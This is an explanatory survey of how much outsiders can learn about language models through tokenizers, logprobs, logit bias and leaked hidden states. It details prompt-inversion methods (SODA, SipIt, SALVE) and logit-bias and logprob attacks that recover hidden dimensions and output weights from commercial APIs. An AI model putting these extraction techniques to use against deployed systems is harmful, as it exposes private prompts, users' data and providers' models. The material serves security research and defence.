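# What counts as black-box access to a language model: tokenizers, logits, weights and the semi-black-box category

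## The parts of a language model and what an outsider can see

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every fragment that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Most people can use the strongest models only by sending text to a company's servers and getting text back, while the company keeps the model itself. Security researchers study what such an outsider can still find out, and they classify attacks by how much of the system the attacker can see. Roughly, a white-box attacker sees everything inside the model, a black-box attacker sees only its inputs and outputs, and a grey-box attacker sees something in between.

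A language model is a series of parts. Companies publish some of them, release limited information about others and keep the rest private, which makes it hard to define what is "inside" the model. The tokenizer is especially hard to classify. It turns text into the integers a model computes with and turns integers back into text, so it is part of the machinery, yet many companies let anyone download it.

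### From text to token IDs

*Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) shows how GPT-2, a model that OpenAI described in 2019, processes the text "Hello world". The tokenizer converts the text into two integers, 15496 and 995. Each integer is a token ID, which stands for a unit of text called a token. Here the tokens are "Hello" and " world", the second including its leading space. The fixed set of tokens available to a model is its vocabulary, written V, and GPT-2's has 50,257 entries. The model receives only the token IDs, not the letters, and Karpathy and Turgutlu argue that this is why language models have had trouble spelling words or reversing strings.

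Byte-pair encoding is the usual compromise between feeding a model single characters and feeding it whole words. Single characters would be simpler, but they make the sequences very long, and a model can attend to only a limited number of tokens at once (1,024 for GPT-2). A list of all whole words would never be complete. Byte-pair encoding began in 1994 as a compression method that repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of bytes in a file with one unused byte. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted it to words by merging characters and character sequences, and GPT-2 brought it to large language models.

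A developer trains such a tokenizer by running a program over a large body of text. The program counts every adjacent pair of symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, records the merge, and repeats. In Karpathy and Turgutlu's example, three merges shorten the string "aaabdaaabac" from eleven symbols to five. The resulting ordered list of merges makes up most of the tokenizer.

Suppose training has produced just three merges:

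1. t + h → th
2. th + e → the
3. i + s → is

To encode "this", the tokenizer splits the word into t, h, i, s and applies the merges in order. *What changes when you randomly choose BPE merge operations?* (2023) describes this standard procedure. Merge 1 gives th, i, s. Merge 2 changes nothing because no e follows th. Merge 3 gives th, is. The word "the" goes from t, h, e to th, e and then to the single token "the". The order matters because merge 2 can apply only after merge 1 has produced "th".

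Each token then gets an ID. If t, h, e, i and s get the IDs 0 to 4, and the merged tokens "th", "the" and "is" get 5, 6 and 7, then "this" becomes 5, 7 and "the" becomes 6. Decoding is easier, since it only requires looking up each ID and joining the pieces. Encoding a text and then decoding it gives back the same text. But decoding a sequence of IDs and then encoding the result may give different IDs, since 5, 2 also decodes to "the", which the tokenizer always encodes as 6.

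GPT-2's tokenizer starts from the 256 possible byte values, so it can encode any text, including emoji and Korean. It also cuts the text into chunks before merging, because its designers found that "dog", "dog." and "dog!" otherwise took up separate slots in the vocabulary. The resulting splits can look arbitrary. For example, the number 127 is one token and 677 is two. Nobody could work out these splits from knowing English, because they depend on the merge list, which depends on the text the developer trained the tokenizer on.

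This list is often public. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, give download locations for the tokenizers of Meta's LLaMA, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-3, Nvidia's Nemotron and DeepSeek's models. They explain that companies charge by the token, and a customer who has the tokenizer can check the bill. Anthropic's *Token counting* documentation describes a more limited way to meet the same need. A customer sends a message to the company's server and gets back only the number of tokens in it, not where the text is split. For example, the message "Hello, Claude" with the instruction "You are a scientist" comes to 14 tokens.

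### From token IDs to probabilities

The next steps use the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. Each token ID selects one row of a large table, and that row is a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through the network's layers, which compute a new vector at every position, called the hidden state. Its length is the hidden dimension. A final matrix converts the hidden state into raw scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary.

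Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the whole thing in one line:

f(p) = softmax(W · g(p))

Here p is the sequence of input tokens, g(p) is the final hidden state, W is the last matrix, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. W has one row per vocabulary token and one column per entry of the hidden state, so it has many more rows than columns. The LLaMA models, for example, have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192.

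Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. Take a vocabulary of three tokens and a prompt such as "She poured a cup of":

| Next token | Logit | e to the logit | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | −0.41 |
| coffee | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | −1.41 |
| milk | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −2.41 |

The last column holds the log-probabilities, or logprobs: the natural logarithms of the probabilities. They matter here because they are the nearest thing to logits that a company is likely to hand out. How near? Written out, the logprob of token i is

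logprob(i) = z(i) − log(e^z(1) + e^z(2) + e^z(3))

where z stands for the logits. The subtracted term is the same for every token, about 2.41 in this example. So the gaps between logprobs equal the gaps between logits exactly, and only the overall level is missing. Add 10 to every logit, making them 12, 11 and 10. The subtracted term goes up by 10 as well, and the logprobs come out unchanged. Someone who sees all the logprobs therefore knows that "tea" leads "coffee" by exactly 1, but can't tell 2 and 1 from 12 and 11. In other words, logprobs fix the logits up to one shared constant, and no probability depends on that constant.

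Normally, only whoever runs the model can see these parts. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model such as LLaMA, but a closed model is run by the company that owns it. That company may keep more than the weights secret. Carlini and colleagues note that the technical reports on GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 omitted even the models' size.

Anyone who has the weights can also compute gradients. A gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which some chosen quantity, such as the probability of "milk", changes as that weight changes. Attackers can also take gradients with respect to the input vectors to learn in which direction to push a prompt to get the answer they want. With some other kinds of network, an outsider can estimate gradients by changing the input slightly and watching the output. Carlini and colleagues point out that this doesn't carry over to language models, because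 the input consists of tokens, and a token such as 15496 can't be changed slightly.

### From probabilities back to text

Sampling then picks one token using these probabilities. The temperature setting divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the toy logits become 4, 2 and 0, and the probability of "tea" rises from 0.665 to 0.867. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1. Top-p sampling drops the least likely tokens. With top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, "tea" and "coffee" together reach 0.910, so "milk" drops out and the other two probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The chosen token's ID is added to the input and the process repeats. The tokenizer turns the generated IDs into text.

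An outsider reaches all this through an API (application programming interface), a documented set of requests that another program can send to the company's servers. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* is the reference page for one such interface. A request contains messages and can also set a temperature and a top-p value. The response contains text and a count of the tokens used. On request, it also includes the logprobs of each output token and of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary that may have 100,000 or more.

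The same page lists a setting called logit bias, which lets the customer add a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any chosen token before sampling. In the example, adding 2 to the logit of "milk" gives "milk" and "tea" a probability of 0.422 each and "coffee" 0.155. Adding 100 makes the model almost certain to choose "milk", and adding −100 means it will almost never do so. Ordinary customers use the setting to steer vocabulary, but an attacker can use it to alter the computation one logit at a time.

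Customers need to know the tokenizer to use logit bias, a documented feature, because they have to specify each token by its ID. OpenAI's help article gives the example of banning the word "time". The customer looks up the IDs for "time" with and without a leading space in tiktoken, OpenAI's public tokenizer library, and sets the bias for both to −100. Even then, the word can reappear with a capital letter or as a string of smaller tokens.

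Access has since narrowed. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature, top-p and logprobs from any request in which the model reasons before answering, and they can't turn reasoning off in two of the models it covers, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, lists temperature and top-p as settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

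An outsider who sees "only the text outputs" of a model may still not see all the text it generated. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that the model's "thinking" is always on and that the API returns empty thinking blocks by default.

### What an attacker might want

Researchers usually begin by stating a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants and knows, and what they can send and observe. Attackers' goals vary a good deal, but three recur in the literature on restricted access.

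An outsider may want to read a prompt that somebody else wrote. Companies that build products on language models often put their own instructions before the user's words, and may prefer to keep them private. Recovering an unseen prompt from the model's output is called prompt inversion. If a model answers "Bogota", a fair guess is that somebody asked for the capital of Colombia. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Language Model Inversion*. They expected the probabilities for a single next token to contain far more detail about the prompt than the sampled text does. Their attacker has no access to weights or activations, but may get all of the next-token probabilities, some of them, text with the ability to set a logit bias, or text alone.

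Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, define the task more loosely. Given a response y, the attacker has to find any member of the set

X(y) = { x in V* : S(P(· | x), y) ≤ ε }

V* is the set of all finite token sequences over the vocabulary, P(· | x) is the model's distribution of responses to prompt x, and ε is a tolerance. Suhail and colleagues call S a similarity measure, but the inequality only makes sense if S works as a distance, with small values meaning a close match. Under this definition, an attacker can succeed by finding a different prompt that has much the same effect as the original. Finding several such prompts may help someone who wants to know which prompts lead to a harmful answer, but it is of little use to someone who wants a company's exact wording.

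Another goal is to learn facts about the model itself, such as some of its weights or its hidden dimension, which often correlates with its total size. This is usually called model stealing. Carlini and colleagues classify these attacks by what the attacker wants. Some attackers only want a copy that performs as well as the original on a particular kind of task, while others want one that behaves the same way on every input, which is much harder.

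The remaining goal is membership inference, in which the attacker holds some data, such as a document or a whole collection, and tries to determine whether the developer trained the model on it. Shokri and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017. In their method, which later work still borrows, the attacker trains imitation models, some with the data and some without, and checks which group the target model's outputs resemble. The answer can matter in court cases such as a June 2025 lawsuit, cited by Tong and colleagues, in which Reddit accused Anthropic of training on its users' posts without permission.

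### Where the tokenizer falls

The three labels look rather coarse compared with this chain. Everybody agrees that an attack is white-box if the attacker has the weights, but usage varies when the attacker has less access. Carlini and colleagues call their targets black-box models, although their attack relies on logprobs or logit bias. Suhail and colleagues reserve "black-box" for attackers who see neither weights nor logits nor anything else internal, and they don't count methods that need the model's probabilities as fully black-box.

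The tokenizer is hard to classify under either usage. It is neither an output nor one of the model's weights, and an attacker may have obtained it without querying the target. "Grey-box" would be accurate in the literal sense of partial knowledge, but the term would then cover both a customer who downloaded a public file to check a bill and an intruder reading hidden states off a company's servers. Omitting the tokenizer from the description is also a problem, because the set X(y) consists of sequences over the vocabulary V, and stating the prompt inversion problem in this form assumes a particular vocabulary.

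## What weights and hidden states allow

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it on any text, as often as their hardware permits, without the developer knowing. An attacker trying to recover a hidden prompt can therefore run their own copy on a guess, compare the result with what they saw from the target model, and try again. Access to the weights is the strongest form of access because they are enough to compute everything that follows from the token IDs, including hidden states, logits and gradients.

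An attacker can have a model's weights without seeing the intermediate results from the run that processed the hidden prompt. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes an attacker who collects answers from a web service while running the same open-weight model locally. This attacker has the weights but sees only text from the service. In distributed inference, several participants each run some of a model's layers and pass the intermediate results along, so an attacker among them may see more than text. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) examines how much of a user's prompt a participant can reconstruct from those results.

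### Searching with gradients

Guessing a prompt at random is impractical unless the prompt is very short. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 2.5 billion two-token prompts and about 10^47 ten-token prompts. The attacker needs a way to find changes that improve a wrong guess, and gradients provide one.

A token ID can't change slightly, but looking up its row in the model's input table is the same as multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Mathematically, those entries can change slightly. The gradient with respect to them estimates, for every position in the guess and every token in the vocabulary, how much swapping in that token would reduce the mismatch with the target's output.

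Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method from 2023, uses these estimates to shortlist promising single-token swaps. At each step it runs the model on several hundred swaps from the shortlist and keeps the best. It has to run the model because the estimates are reliable only for small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one. Attackers also use gradients from open models to find adversarial inputs, which make a model misbehave, and then try those inputs on closed models.

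### SODA

GCG always works with a real token sequence. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) introduced SODA (Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam), which instead lets each position hold a blend of tokens during the search.

For each position, SODA keeps one adjustable number per vocabulary token. It divides these numbers by a low temperature and applies a softmax to get each token's share of the blend. Suppose the vocabulary is just "tea", "coffee" and "milk". All three numbers start at 0, so the blend is initially a third of each. If the search moves them to 0.2, 0.05 and 0, then at a temperature of 0.05 the blend becomes 93.6% "tea", 4.7% "coffee" and 1.7% "milk".

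The attacker has to choose a prompt length in advance. SODA then repeats four steps:

1. Run the model on the blends and measure the mismatch between its output and the target's.
2. Compute the gradient of the mismatch and adjust the numbers with a modified version of Adam, a standard optimiser that smooths recent gradients and scales each step to their size.
3. Multiply all the numbers by a constant between 0.9 and 0.98, depending on the model, which pulls them back towards zero.
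4. Take the token with the highest number at each position, run the model on that real sequence, and stop if the mismatch is zero up to numerical error.

In most of the experiments, SODA also clears Adam's running averages every 50 iterations and starts again from random numbers every 1,500 iterations. On the smallest model, leaving out the third step cut the share of exact recoveries from 79.5% to 20.0%, and leaving out the resets cut it to 44.2%.

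How SODA measures the mismatch depends on what the attacker has seen. With logits, it adds up the distances between the two sets of next-token probabilities. With text alone, it assumes that the target always picked its most likely token, as happens at a temperature of zero. Each output token then contributes

(highest probability of any token) − (probability of the token the target produced)

where both probabilities come from running the model on the guess. Suppose the target answered "coffee", and a guess gives "tea" a probability of 0.665 and "coffee" 0.245. The mismatch is 0.42. It falls to zero as soon as "coffee" comes out on top, whether at 0.4 or at 0.9, and a great many prompts can bring that about.

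Skapars and colleagues tested SODA on 1,000 random token sequences of each length from one to ten, with all the logits for one output token. These are the percentages that it recovered exactly, with every token right and in the right place:

| Model | Vocabulary | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 50,257 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 86.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 (85M) | 50,257 | 99.3 | 93.7 | 29.4 | 0.2 |
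| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 50,257 | 99.7 | 92.2 | 32.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 151,936 | 93.2 | 67.4 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 151,936 | 93.8 | 42.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

The two GPT-2 models were about equally hard to invert, although one has nearly 18 times as many parameters as the other. Skapars and colleagues conclude that prompt length and vocabulary size matter more than the number of parameters. The evidence is strong for length but weaker for vocabulary, because the comparison includes only two vocabulary sizes and the Qwen models differ from the others in more than vocabulary size. All five models are tiny by current standards, yet a full search of 100,000 iterations on the largest took about 25 minutes per prompt.

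On the same task, averaged over all ten lengths on TinyStories-33M, SODA recovered 79.5% of the sequences, compared with 19.7% for the next best method and 11.8% for GCG.

Real prompts are natural text, which is easier for an attacker to recover than random tokens. On the same model, SODA recovered 87.6% of short excerpts from Reddit comments and 95.7% of excerpts from children's stories like those in the model's training data. Skapars and colleagues suspect that the logits contain more information about text that resembles the training data. Adding a penalty for unnatural guesses raised the recovery rate for the stories only slightly, to 98.1%, and lowered it for random sequences.

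With 100 different random starts, SODA recovered natural sequences of up to 17 tokens. One shorter example, at 11 tokens, is "Once upon a time, there was a little boy named". We can't infer from these successes how often a search at that length works. In a test on 5,000 synthetic messages of 15 to 24 tokens, SODA recovered none exactly. It did correctly place 139 of roughly 20,000 tokens of personal information, including nine from passwords.

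### How much output the attacker needs

Skapars and colleagues also varied how much of the output SODA could see. This experiment used TinyStories-33M, random prompts of one to three tokens and only 1,000 iterations. The table gives the percentage of prompts that SODA recovered exactly:

| Logits seen per output token | 1 output token | 25 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 0.7 | 14.8 | 16.7 |
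| Top 1 | 1.6 | 43.8 | 69.0 |
| Top 5 | 19.5 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| Top 25 | 54.7 | 93.4 | 91.6 |
| Top 100 | 91.8 | 94.9 | 93.3 |
| All 50,257 | 99.9 | 96.2 | 94.1 |

The top 100 logits, about 0.2% of the total, are nearly as useful for recovering prompts as the full set. Output text is far less useful. Given 25 tokens of it, SODA recovers only 3.6% of random prompts up to ten tokens long.

The attacker also needs to know whether a match is the real prompt. Skapars and colleagues tested this on random prompts of up to three tokens. With text from a single output token, 98.2% of the prompts that SODA accepted as matches were wrong. That share fell to 48.8% with ten output tokens and to zero with 50. With at least the top two logits, SODA produced no false positives, even from a single output token. They also gave SODA deliberately wrong lengths for prompts of up to five tokens, and again found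 no false matches. An attacker who doesn't know the length can therefore try one after another until SODA finds a match. The attacker learns much less from a failed search, because the prompt may have a different length or SODA may have missed it.

### Different prompts, different hidden states

A theorem about hidden states probably explains why SODA never found a second prompt with the same logits. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a transformer, the standard design for language models, almost surely gives different prompts different hidden states at the last token. A function that always gives different outputs for different inputs is called injective.

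A transformer can be invertible over token sequences even though parts of it discard information. For example, adding the same number to every entry of a vector doesn't change the output of a standard normalisation layer. But users can only send a model sequences of tokens, not arbitrary vectors, and there are finitely many sequences up to a given maximum length. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) draws the same distinction, describing language models as invertible over real token sequences but not over arbitrary inputs.

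The theorem applies to models in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. It assumes that the vocabulary and the prompt length are finite, that the model's components are smooth in a strong sense called real-analytic, that the initial weights come at random from a continuous distribution, and that training consists of finitely many gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

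s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

where s and s′ are prompts, θ is the trained weights, and r is the final hidden state at the last token.

The proof treats the squared distance between the hidden states of two fixed prompts as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so either it is zero everywhere or its zeros form a set with no volume, just as a curve drawn on paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. Randomly chosen weights therefore have zero probability of making the two states coincide. Since there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair coincides is also zero. Training doesn't undo this, because a gradient descent step can't flatten a region that has volume into a set that has none.

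Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 model families and found that all of them use real-analytic activation functions, as the theorem requires. The theorem fits real training less well. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to Adam but notes that the guarantee doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, both common in practice. The theorem also applies to exact real numbers, not the rounded ones computers use.

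For models in use, the experiments matter more than the proof. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs. They counted a pair as a collision only if the two states were less than about one millionth apart, and found none. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart. The closest pairs they inspected were pieces of code that differed only by a few line breaks at the end.

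Rounding the weights to four bits produced no collisions either. Von Strauss found a few after rounding the hidden states to four bits, which is less surprising because coarse rounding can make two nearby vectors identical.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) sketches a proof that the full set of next-token probabilities, like the hidden states, is almost surely different for every prompt. This fits SODA's results with full logits, but it doesn't explain why the top two logits were already enough in the experiments.

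### SipIt

An injective function has an inverse, but computing it may be impractical. Nikolaou and colleagues also found SipIt, a fast way to compute the inverse for an attacker who has the hidden states at every position of the prompt.

SipIt can recover a prompt one token at a time because a hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its position. Suppose an attacker has obtained the two hidden states for "this", which the toy eight-token tokenizer encodes as 5, 7. They run the model on each of the eight tokens, and only token 5 reproduces the first state. They then try each of the eight tokens after 5, and only 7 reproduces the second state. This takes at most 16 tests, while there are 64 possible pairs. In general, SipIt needs at most T × |V| tests for a prompt of T tokens, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary, that is about a million tests,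 compared with 10^94 possible prompts.

Gradients make the search for each token much faster. SipIt starts with an arbitrary vector in place of the unknown token, uses the gradient to adjust it so that the resulting hidden state moves towards the leaked one, and tests the tokens whose vectors are nearest to the adjusted one. On GPT-2, with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token and took 28 seconds per prompt on average. Testing tokens in random order also recovered everything but took over an hour. On Llama-3.1-8B, SipIt tried only around 0.2% of the vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens at each position and again made no mistakes.

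Small errors in the leaked states don't stop the attack. If the error at a position is less than half the minimum distance between the hidden states of any two candidate tokens there, the correct token's state is still the closest to the leaked one.

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used GPT-2 to try a variant that finishes adjusting the vector before it tests any tokens. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with more steps and a longer list of candidates. In a direct comparison, SipIt recovered all 100 prompts at 0.65 seconds per token, while the variant's most accurate setting recovered 96 at about 31 seconds per token. Most of the variant's mistakes involved very common tokens such as "the", " and" and " of", whose vectors lie close together. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover, and those are often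 what a user would most want to keep private. The attacker can also tell when a recovery has failed, because a wrong token leaves a mismatch many orders of magnitude larger than a right one.

SipIt's main limitation is that it needs a hidden state for every position. The theorem implies that the last hidden state alone identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way to recover the prompt from it to future work. They mention that an attacker might get the full set of hidden states through leaked caches, shared inference or APIs that expose internal values. They argue that companies should protect stored hidden states as carefully as prompts.

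### Why this doesn't make text invertible

The theorem that language models are invertible doesn't imply that anyone can work back from an answer to the question. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 different 50-token passages from Wikipedia and added the same ending to each, which asked the model to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word was "dog" every time. The hidden states were all different, but an outsider who sees only "dog" can't tell which passage came before it.

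Counting leads to the same conclusion. At a temperature of zero, GPT-2 has 50,257 possible one-token answers, and there are about 2.5 billion two-token prompts, so on average about 50,000 of those prompts share each answer. The information is lost when the model's probabilities are reduced to a single chosen token, a step the theorem doesn't cover.

Longer answers contain more information about the prompt, but the attacker still has to find it. When SODA was given 50 tokens of output text, every match it found was correct, but it found only 16.5% of the prompts, and those were at most three tokens long.

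Hu and colleagues met the same difficulty with far more text. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a system prompt telling it to love a certain animal, had it continue sequences of numbers, and collected 10,000 of the answers. They then tried to recover the prompt from the answers, using the weights. They proved that, under mild conditions, the true prompt fits better than any other with unlimited data. The true prompt also had the best score in this experiment, with an average loss of 0.410 (lower is better), compared with 0.523 for no prompt. GCG reached 0.470, and two methods that blend tokens, as SODA does, reached 0.461 and 0.452, but all three returned gibberish. None named the animal in any of 20 runs.

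Hu and colleagues' own method, SALVE, aims for semantic reconstruction, which means recovering a prompt's meaning but not its exact wording. It first learns a set of vectors that work well in place of the system prompt, without requiring them to match any tokens. Then it prompts the model to put those vectors into words and keeps the wordings that fit the data best. In 18 of 20 runs, the result named the right animal. For the prompt about cats, it described an assistant with "a profound love for cats", which is close to the original in meaning but uses different words.

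### What each attack requires

| Attack | Weights | What the attacker sees of the target's run | Use of the tokenizer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA with logits | All | Some or all logits for at least one output token | Turning recovered IDs into text | Exact for many short prompts |
| SODA with text | All | Output text from a model at temperature zero | Turning output into IDs, and recovered IDs into text | Exact for a few very short prompts |
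| SipIt | Up to the layer that leaked | Hidden states at every position | Turning recovered IDs into text | Exact |
| SALVE | All | Thousands of answers, with the queries that led to them | Turning queries, answers and candidate prompts into IDs | Similar meaning |

The tokenizer appears in every row, but it is rarely an extra obstacle. Developers of open-weight models normally publish it with the weights, and Słowikowski and Majewski list both as part of white-box access. The weights are of little use without the tokenizer, because the model's input table is arranged by token ID and doesn't contain the tokens' spelling. An attacker who had GPT-2's weights and the leaked hidden states for the prompt "Hello world", but no tokenizer, could still run SipIt and recover the token IDs 15496 and 995. This is a token-level exact reconstruction, meaning that every token ID is correct, but the attacker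 would still have to work out which words the IDs stand for.

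## What log-probabilities reveal about a closed model, and what APIs still return

A company that returns logprobs reveals something about its model's weights, even if it keeps the weights themselves private. The output matrix W turns a short hidden state into a much longer list of logits, so the logits can't all vary independently. Anyone who sees enough of them can work out the length of the hidden state and even recover much of W.

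### Why a few logits determine the rest

The logits are W · h, where h is the hidden state. Take a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension, d, of 2:

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, h = (2, 1) | Prompt B, h = (1, 3) | Prompt C, h = (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| coffee | 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| milk | 1, −2 | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| water | −1, 1 | −1 | 2 | 5 |

For every prompt, logit("milk") = logit("tea") − 2 × logit("coffee"), and logit("water") = logit("coffee") − logit("tea"). The logits of "tea" and "coffee" therefore determine the other two.

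An outsider can use this without knowing W. Suppose they have all four logits for prompts A and B, but only the logits of "tea" and "coffee" for prompt C, which are 0 and 5. Because the hidden state has only two entries, C's logits must equal a times A's plus b times B's, for some numbers a and b. "Tea" gives 2a + b = 0 and "coffee" gives a + 3b = 5, so a = −1 and b = 2. The logit of "milk" must then be −1 × 0 + 2 × (−5) = −10, and that of "water" −1 × (−1) + 2 × 2 = 5, as in the table.

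A full-scale model's possible logit vectors all lie in a space of at most d dimensions, however large its vocabulary. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) calls this space the model's image.

Each prompt's logprobs equal its logits minus a constant that changes from prompt to prompt. This is the same as adding a column of ones to W and an extra entry to the hidden state, so logprob vectors lie in a space of at most d + 1 dimensions. Subtracting the logprob of "tea" from all the others cancels the constant and removes the extra dimension. Subtracting the average logprob, as Finlayson and colleagues do, also works.

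### Measuring the hidden dimension

The attacker sends the model many different prompts and stacks the resulting vectors as rows of a matrix. Its rank is the number of rows that aren't linear combinations of earlier rows. In the example, prompt C doesn't raise the rank because its logits are twice B's minus A's, and the rank stays at 2 no matter how many prompts follow. With a real model, the rank rises by one with each prompt until it reaches d.

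Rounding errors complicate this, because they prevent any row of measured numbers from being an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions and gives each a singular value measuring how much of the data lies along it. Directions that come only from rounding have far smaller singular values than real ones. The attacker sorts the values and looks for the sharpest drop, measured as the ratio between neighbours. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop comes almost exactly at the 2,048th value, but the attacker needs slightly more than 2,048 prompts to see it.

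For five of six open models, the attack's estimate of the hidden dimension was within 1 of the true value. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768. Carlini and colleagues found that this was because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

To find d, the attacker needs the logits of only somewhat more than d tokens. With logits for the whole vocabulary, the same decomposition also gives W, but only up to multiplication by an unknown d × d matrix. For instance, doubling the first column of W in the example and halving the first entry of every hidden state leaves all the logits unchanged, so the attacker can't distinguish the two versions, however many outputs they collect. After allowing for this ambiguity, the recovered matrices differed from the true ones by between 0.00003 and 0.0006 per entry on average, compared with about 0.02 for a random guess.

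W is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, it contains about 131 million of the roughly 7 billion weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layers below, where the computation is no longer linear.

### Getting every logit through logit bias

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned the full list of logits. But if an API accepts a logit bias, an attacker can reconstruct the list from very little output.

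In the three-token example from the first section, "tea", "coffee" and "milk" have logits of 2, 1 and 0 and logprobs of −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. If the model always returns its most likely token, it returns "tea" when no bias is applied. An attacker can use bisection to find the smallest bias that makes it return "coffee" instead. If they know this bias is between 0 and 3, they try 1.5 first. The model returns "coffee", so the answer is at most 1.5. It then returns "tea" at 0.75, "coffee" at 1.125 and "tea" at 0.9375. Each query halves the interval, which closes in on 1.

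Call this smallest bias β. At β the two logits are level, so the token's original logit was β below the top one. Logprobs have the same gaps as logits, which gives

logprob(token) = logprob(top token) − β

For "coffee", β is 1, and −0.41 − 1 = −1.41. For "milk", β is 2, and −0.41 − 2 = −2.41. Both results match. Adding β instead would give "coffee" a logprob of 0.59, which means an impossible probability of 1.8.

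The attacker doesn't even need the API to return the top logprob, because the probabilities must add up to one:

logprob(top token) = −log(sum of e^(−β) over all tokens)

The top token has a β of 0, so the sum in the example is 1 + 0.368 + 0.135 = 1.503, and the top logprob is −0.41. Text output and logit bias are therefore enough to recover every logprob. Morris and colleagues used this kind of search in 2023 to get the probabilities for prompt inversion.

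Finlayson and colleagues estimate that recovering one full list of logprobs takes 800,000 queries, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, biases up to 100 and a precision of one millionth. That figure seems too low. It implies eight queries per token, which is the base-10 logarithm of 100 million, the maximum bias divided by the precision. But bisection halves the interval with each query, so the number needed per token is the base-2 logarithm, about 27, which would bring the total to around 2.7 million.

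Logprobs make the job much cheaper. If an API returns the five most likely tokens with their logprobs, the attacker can add the same large bias B to four chosen tokens, so that they appear in the top five next to the token that normally wins. For each of the four,

logit(top) − logit(token) = logprob(top) − logprob(token) + B

where both logprobs come from the biased query. Adding a bias of 2 to "milk" makes it exactly as likely as "tea", so the logprobs cancel and the gap is 2, as it should be. (Carlini and colleagues print this formula with −B, which would give −2.)

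A company could try to stop this by returning only the top token's logprob and allowing only biases of 0 and −1. The attack still works, because lowering one token's logit makes all the others slightly more likely. If the attacker lowers "milk" by 1, the probability of "tea" rises from 0.665 to 0.705. The ratio of the old probability to the new is 0.943, and

(0.943 − 1) / (1/e − 1) = 0.090

which is the original probability of "milk". For a rare token the ratio is so close to 1 that rounding destroys most of the information, so this method is much less precise than the others. Carlini and colleagues compared several methods by how closely the recovered logits matched the true ones:

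| What the API returns | Allowed bias | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | Any | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top logprob only | 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Text only, searching one token at a time | Any | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Text only, searching many tokens at once | Any | 3.7 | 18.0 |

The last method biases many tokens in the same query. The winner's identity then tells the attacker something about all of them.

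These methods use token IDs but not the rest of the tokenizer. The attacker doesn't need to know where the tokenizer splits words, or even what text an ID stands for.

### The attacks of 2024

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the five-logprob version of their attack on five of the company's models that were available at the start of 2024.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering W |
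|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

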